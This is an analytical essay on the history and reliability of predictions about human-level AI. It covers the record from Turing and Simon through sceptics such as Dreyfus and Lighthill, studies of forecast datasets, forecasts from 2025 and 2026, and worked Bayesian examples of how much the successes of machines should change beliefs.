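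| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average questioner will wrongly identify the machine at least 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Missed; GPT-4.5 reached 73 per cent in 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
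| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; it happened between 1996 and 2026, depending on what counts as important |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed; there is no agreed date since |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed; still untrue |
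| Herbert Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | Twenty years on, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine this century is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
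| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence | 2021 | Missed; he had already dropped the estimate |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, with a computer passing the Turing test by 2029 | 2030 | Open |

None of the predictions in the table whose deadlines have passed came true on time. Some of the narrower ones came true late. Chess took 40 years instead of 10, and Turing's game took 75 instead of 50. Home computers had about as much storage by 2000 as Turing had thought necessary, so machines did not miss his deadline for lack of that much storage.

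McCarthy thought Newell and Simon were over-optimistic because their idea of the task was too simple. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, treated solving a problem as turning one expression into another by a fixed set of allowed steps. That works for logic, but Simon also expected computers to solve less orderly problems. His example was writing a company's sick-leave policy, and nobody can list the allowed steps for that.

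I. J. Good changed his predicted date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which put his central estimate fifteen years later than in 1959.

Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate some of the early hype. He doubts that Herbert Simon's "any work that a man can do" meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence is weak, because comparative advantage determines who does which job most economically, and people can have it even when machines are better at everything. Simon himself distinguished what machines would be capable of "technologically"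 from what people would do "economically".

Muehlhauser is more persuasive about the most extreme quotation. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky's record should include his 1967 prediction but not this quotation.

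### What the sceptics predicted

Sceptics were better at predicting dates than at predicting which tasks machines could not do. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He replied that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. But he had also argued that strong players focus on a promising part of the board before they calculate. He thought a machine that only counted out moves would fail because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly, but Deep Blue later beat Kasparov largely by this method.

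Muehlhauser found the criticisms of 1960s methods in Dreyfus's 1965 report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected the report to be poor. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Dreyfus therefore predicted well what those methods could do, but not what computers in general could do.

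The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) was the most damaging sceptical forecast for the field, and it destroyed the British academic establishment's confidence in AI for almost a decade. The applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote the main part for Britain's Science Research Council after two months of reading and correspondence. He looked 25 years ahead, to about 1997, and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century.

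His judgements about particular tasks proved wrong over time. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise words spoken by many different people only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1997 machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques, and shops sold software that took dictation. He also doubted that translation programs would be versatile enough to be commercially valuable, and that judgement remained correct for some years longer.

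Lighthill was right about general systems. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported the opposite view, that it was unrealistic to expect in the twentieth century general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and none appeared. He also expected AI to split into separate specialities, and it largely did until the 2010s, when similar neural networks became the main method for image recognition, speech and translation.

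Lighthill noted that chess programs had reached only the standard of an experienced amateur. In his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy answered that he would lose a £250 bet if they could do no better by 1978. The bet was with David Levy, a Scottish chess master who had wagered in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet, but in 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

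Later critics continued to name tasks they expected to be hard for machines. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat the best humans at Go. A program beat a top player nineteen years later. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could hardly do, because nobody could state the rules a driver follows. Google's experimental cars were driving in ordinary traffic by 2010. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

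Several of these critics argued that a machine could not do a task because no one could state a method for doing it. Training removed the need to state the method. Their record is therefore evidence against that kind of argument, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of objection, such as a lack of data.

### Forecasts with wide margins

McCarthy became more cautious with age. According to Muehlhauser, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take "five to 500 years". In 2007 he still said maybe five years, maybe five hundred, though he was willing to bet on this century. The 1977 range, from 1982 to 2477, was so wide that it was unlikely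 to be wrong, but it was reasonable for someone who believed that the missing ideas were unknown.

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the probability of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close. Human-level AI arrived in less than sixteen years by the standard that Chen and colleagues used in February 2026, but under a stricter standard his first forecast remains open until 2040.

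### A study of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond famous examples. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories. The first is that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death. An edited version of the data, in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, likewise shows almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. The second theory is that people always predict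 AI about twenty years away, near enough to be exciting but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. This theory fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33.

Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet when they concluded that experts predict no better than anyone else, as Grace (2016) explained with their agreement in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the same people appeared in both groups. After Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people outside AI and futurism. The groups therefore differ, although predictions in some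 of them do cluster around twenty years.

They also found that 15 predictions already known to be wrong had much the same spread of times until AI as the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are short partly because long ones have not had time to fail. Suppose that in 1980, and again in 2000, four people predicted AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. By 2012, the first three predictions from 1980 would have failed, but only the first from 2000. The failed predictions would average 17.5 years and the whole set 25, although both groups had predicted the same numbers of years.

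Their explanation of why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive has held up best. Experts develop good judgement when they get quick and frequent feedback, and nobody gets such feedback on predictions about a machine that does not exist yet. People are also much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an idea whose timing nobody could predict was a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

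### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters since 2025 have had much more feedback, because benchmarks and company revenues change every few months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen.

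Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

The largest error concerned open problems. In December 2024 the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast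 "pure fantasy".

These errors are less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who expected it to fade was likely to underestimate mathematics, programming and revenue together, so a long list of misses may reflect one mistake about the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

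Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of its pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. Even so, the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

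### Which predictions people remember

A different choice of forecasts from the same years gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Todd relied heavily on panels in which everyone answers the same questions, so his sample is less biased towards dramatic claims, though he too chose which results to discuss.

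The early record has the same problem. The database behind Armstrong and Sotala's study contains six public predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than thirty years away. Ordinary researchers were much more cautious in a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers of 63 of them about adult human-level AI. One expected it in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50. So 46 of the 63 expected it to take at least 50 years, and did not share the overoptimism for which their generation is famous.

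Optimists have more reason to publish a date than people who expect little to happen soon. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates very roughly that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. Case studies of famous predictions, such as the five in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), can explain how particular people went wrong but not how common such errors are.

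Whether a prediction has a deadline also affects how it can be scored. The claim that machines will never do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed by waiting, while the claim that they will do it eventually can be confirmed but never refuted that way. A count of settled claims without deadlines will therefore tend to favour the optimists, whichever side is right in the end. Only claims with deadlines can be settled either way, so bets like David Levy's are more informative.

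### Missed dates and "eventually"

A missed deadline is some evidence against the claim that machines will eventually match people, but how much depends on how soon one expected success. Suppose that in 1956 someone was 80 per cent sure that human-level AI would come within 200 years, with every year equally likely, and otherwise expected it never to come. After 70 years without it, 130 of the 200 years remain, so the 0.8 shrinks to 0.8 × 130/200 = 0.52, while the 0.2 for never stays the same. The person should now be 0.52/(0.52 + 0.2), or about 72 per cent, sure. Someone who had been equally sure it would come within 100 years should now be about 55 per cent sure. This calculation ignores what machines learned to do in the meantime, which is evidence for the claim.

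Critics' mistaken claims that machines could not do particular tasks do not settle the question either. Critics tend to name tasks that are just out of reach at the time, such as chess in 1965 and research mathematics in 2025, and those are the tasks machines are most likely to master next. The same run of successes would have occurred whether machines were eventually going to match people at everything or were never going to learn a job over several months.

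## How much confidence the evidence supports

Hubert Dreyfus thought people who count every new success as progress towards human-level AI make an elementary mistake. He compared them to someone who says the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already named this the first-step fallacy. A first step is progress only if the remaining steps are possible, and taking it does not show that they are.

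Machines' successes so far are some evidence against a barrier to further progress, even if there is one, because it could have stopped them earlier. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how much these successes should count.

### A worked example

For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / Σ P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) × P(*H*ᵢ)

P(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(*E* | *H*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*H* | *E*) is the revised probability. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, so the revised probabilities add up to 1.

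Suppose that abilities fall into five levels, from lowest to highest: champion chess, fluent conversation, proofs of famous conjectures, learning a new job over several months, and founding a new field of research. A barrier at one level means that machines will never reach that level or any above it. Someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that there is no barrier and a 10 per cent probability of a barrier at each of the five levels. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

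Machines have reached level 3, which rules out a barrier at level 1, 2 or 3. If we assume for now that they were certain to reach it without such a barrier, the remaining hypotheses keep their starting weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so the probability of no barrier is 0.5/0.7, or 71 per cent. The last column of the table shows the probabilities if developers then spend five years failing to reach level 4, assuming that this failure is certain with a barrier at level 4 and has a 30 per cent chance otherwise.

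| Hypothesis | At the start | After reaching level 3 | After five years of failure at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 50% | 71% | 54% |
| Barrier at level 1, 2 or 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier at level 4 | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| Barrier at level 5 | 10% | 14% | 11% |

The rise from 50 to 71 per cent comes entirely from ruling out the three lower barriers. "No barrier" was five times as likely as a barrier at level 5 at the start, and it still is after three successes, so Dreyfus was right on this point.

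The ratio changes only if the evidence was more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Machines might have taken until 2100 to reach level 3, so how early they reached it can matter. Suppose they had a 60 per cent chance of reaching it by 2026 if there is no barrier, but only a 40 per cent chance if there is one at level 4 or 5, perhaps because progress slows near a barrier. The weights become 0.30, 0.04 and 0.04, and the probability of no barrier rises to 79 per cent. If the chance was 40 per cent in every case, the speed of progress is not evidence for or against a barrier, and the probability stays at 71 per cent.

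Abilities do not come in a fixed order. A program could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be useless in an unfamiliar kitchen, so success at one kind of task may not rule out barriers to success at others. Chess, Go and mathematics all have exact rules and a clear test of success, so machines that master all three rule out fewer barriers than the number of successes suggests.

### Starting odds, and barriers named in advance

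People who accept the same evidence and the same rule can still disagree widely. The next table shows how the views of four people with different starting views change when machines reach level 3, again assuming that machines were certain to get there unless a barrier stopped them.

| Where the person expected a barrier | No barrier, at the start | No barrier, after level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at each level | 50% | 71% |
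| 45% at level 3, 5% at level 5 | 50% | 91% |
| 50% at level 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 19% at each level | 5% | 12% |

The second person named a barrier that machines then passed, so they have to change their mind a great deal. The third stays at 50 per cent after the same events, which is reasonable if they had a good argument for level 5 beforehand. But a critic who first put the barrier at level 1 and moved it up each time machines advanced would also still be at 50 per cent, without justification. Others can tell these two people apart only if they wrote down their barriers in advance.

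Landgrebe and Smith deserve credit for predicting that machines would fail on unfamiliar problems, but Astra's results on games with hidden rules count against that prediction. They also argued in October 2026 that adequate models for open-ended and constantly changing surroundings "are not and will not become achievable". The games barely test this second claim, so they give little reason to become more or less confident in it.

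In the philosopher Toby Ord's view, AI systems have hardly begun to show that they can think of important questions or open up new areas of mathematics. He presents this as a higher barrier, but only as one that machines have not yet passed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes him and answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. That is a good reply to anyone who thought such problems required these abilities, but it does not show that AI will develop them.

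### Who has to prove what

Rapaport argues that anyone who says machines will *never* match people needs a proof, not just a list of things machines cannot yet do. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. Mathematicians accept Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No argument that cognition is not computable, including those based on Gödel's theorem, has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

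This conclusion is modest. Rapaport says he is not arguing "exactly that AI will succeed", and he leaves physical limits aside. The obvious objection is that something can be impossible before anyone proves it. Starting with the Greeks, mathematicians spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compasses. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists.

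Seventy years of argument have produced no proof of a barrier that stops machines from matching human intellectual performance. This is some evidence that no barrier exists, provided that people would have had a fair chance of proving one that did. Suppose a barrier is as likely as not, and that if it existed there would be a 30 per cent chance that someone would have proved it by now. The absence of a proof then has a probability of 0.7 if there is a barrier and 1 if there isn't, so it raises the probability of no barrier only slightly, from 50 to 59 per cent.

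Rapaport's standard also leaves out some good reasons for saying "never". Physicists say that perpetual motion machines will never work because of well-tested laws of nature, not because of a theorem. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can obtain an adequate model, not that a computer could not run one, so the lack of a proof of non-computability does not answer their objection.

Anyone who says that machines are *certain* to match people also needs a proof. The argument from simulation doesn't provide one, because it depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is a conjecture. Since neither side has a proof, both have to argue about probabilities.

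### Is it possible at all?

Surveys rarely ask whether human-level machines are possible. Most ask when they will arrive, so a respondent who thinks they are impossible has to choose the latest option. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did offer "never" when they surveyed conference participants and leading AI authors in 2012 and 2013, receiving 170 replies. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

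For the 50 per cent question, 4.1 per cent of respondents chose "never", and for the 90 per cent question 16.5 per cent did. These figures overstate how many respondents think such a machine is impossible. Someone who is 85 per cent sure that it will come eventually should answer "never" to the second question, because their confidence will not reach 90 per cent.

### By what date?

The most careful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked what year they expected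 this to happen, if it did.

The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is demanding. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

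The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Removing that assumption means multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8, which gives roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, passing 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

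The remaining 20 per cent includes the possibility that AGI never arrives, but also that it arrives after 2100, that it costs too much, that a war or ban prevents it, or that a panel cannot agree whether it has arrived.

These forecasts already look slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. When the institute's survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four fifths of the growth expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. Murphy and colleagues report that in the panel's first round, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem,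 or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year later.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as any of this evidence. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. The questions mean nearly the same thing, yet the combined forecasts reached 50 per cent probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that such dates also depend on the analyst, who has to choose a curve to fit the only three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave, and then a way of combining the curves.

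The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also had problems with wording. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after confusing forecasts of what panelists would agree on with forecasts of what would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticizes another question for offering only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, which left no suitable answer for anyone who expected less than the slow scenario. Neither complaint overturns the AGI forecasts, but the AGI question is also about what the panel will agree on, and experts may argue over whether AGI exists long after a machine can do the work.

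Forecasts for the next few years differ most between people who build AI and everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5 per cent of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. A Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower achievement than the institute's AGI, so someone could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050.

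In November, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought the gap between them was fairly small, and a 20 per cent chance within about two years would not have been a sceptical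 forecast in any earlier decade.

### By present methods?

Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon is most useful as a warning about methods, since people did eventually reach the moon by other means. Many researchers have similar doubts about current methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

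That result is compatible with the 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, because a respondent could expect someone to find a better approach. It also dates quickly, because "current approaches" in early 2025 meant something different from the methods of late 2026, which rely far more on reinforcement learning and on models that work as agents. If today's methods lead to AGI, the respondents and their critics could still argue about whether scaling was responsible.

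Patel is less optimistic about present methods than his dates suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it "totally wrong" to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on whether models that cannot learn a job will be good enough at AI research to find a design that can.

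Patel's evidence is about research speed. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Patel argues that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding, while a company only wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Trying thousands of ideas is therefore worthwhile even if nobody learns why one works.

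He is right about what companies want. But the comparison with mathematics is too generous, because checking an idea in AI research takes an experiment, and methods that work best in small experiments sometimes do worse than others in large ones. METR's finding also covers only well-scoped tasks, and someone still has to choose continual learning as the problem to solve and define what would count as solving it. Faster research is strong evidence that the next improvements will come sooner, but weaker evidence that they will include the missing ability, which is the inference Dreyfus warned against.

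### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic's staff know its models well, but they also have reasons to expect a lot from them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the firm as a $1 trillion public company, a valuation that makes sense only if AI becomes far more useful. People who expect little from AI are also unlikely to apply to work there. The 1,334 answers are not independent of one another either. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks.

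The staff may also have seen something that outsiders have not yet seen. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that AI agents at Anthropic work six times as many hours as the human employees. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff but only 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time for some task to a quarter or less. The two groups nevertheless had similar views of what AI can do today. They disagree mainly about how far to extrapolate, where hopes and interests have the most room to influence an answer.

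In the forecasts that Todd scored, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters, so ignoring the leaders would have made an outsider's forecasts worse. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that the leaders' incentives are strong enough to make their forecasts weak evidence, which would be a good reason to discount the forecasts if nobody had checked them. Academics have interests too, since a researcher whose work depends on another approach has some reason to hope that scaling fails.

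Public changes of mind are a biased sample of how forecasters respond to new evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many that followed METR's report in November and includes a section on sceptics, but forecasters who read the report and did not change their predicted dates had much less reason to write about it.

### From "can" to "will"

A forecast of what will happen includes the chance that people decide not to build the machine or lose the means to. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters and divides them into motivational ones, where people do not want the result enough, and situational ones, where a disaster or some other circumstance stops them. Müller and Bostrom tried to exclude situational defeaters by telling respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's question did not include that assumption.

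The distinction matters most when the forecaster is also urging action that could prevent the predicted outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development continues on its current trajectory without slowing down. He also urged the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. If they take his advice and no such superintelligence appears that year, his forecast will not have failed, because it assumed no slowdown.

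The same reasoning can be used to work out what a forecast implies about ability. Suppose an expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, and a 10 per cent chance that a war or a lasting ban will stop people from building it if they become able to. That expert must put the chance that people become able to build it at 0.8/0.9, or about 89 per cent. If the chance of being stopped were 20 per cent, the expert would have to be certain that people will become able to build it. Two experts with the same forecast can therefore disagree considerably about what engineers can do, and a survey that collects only the forecast will not show this.
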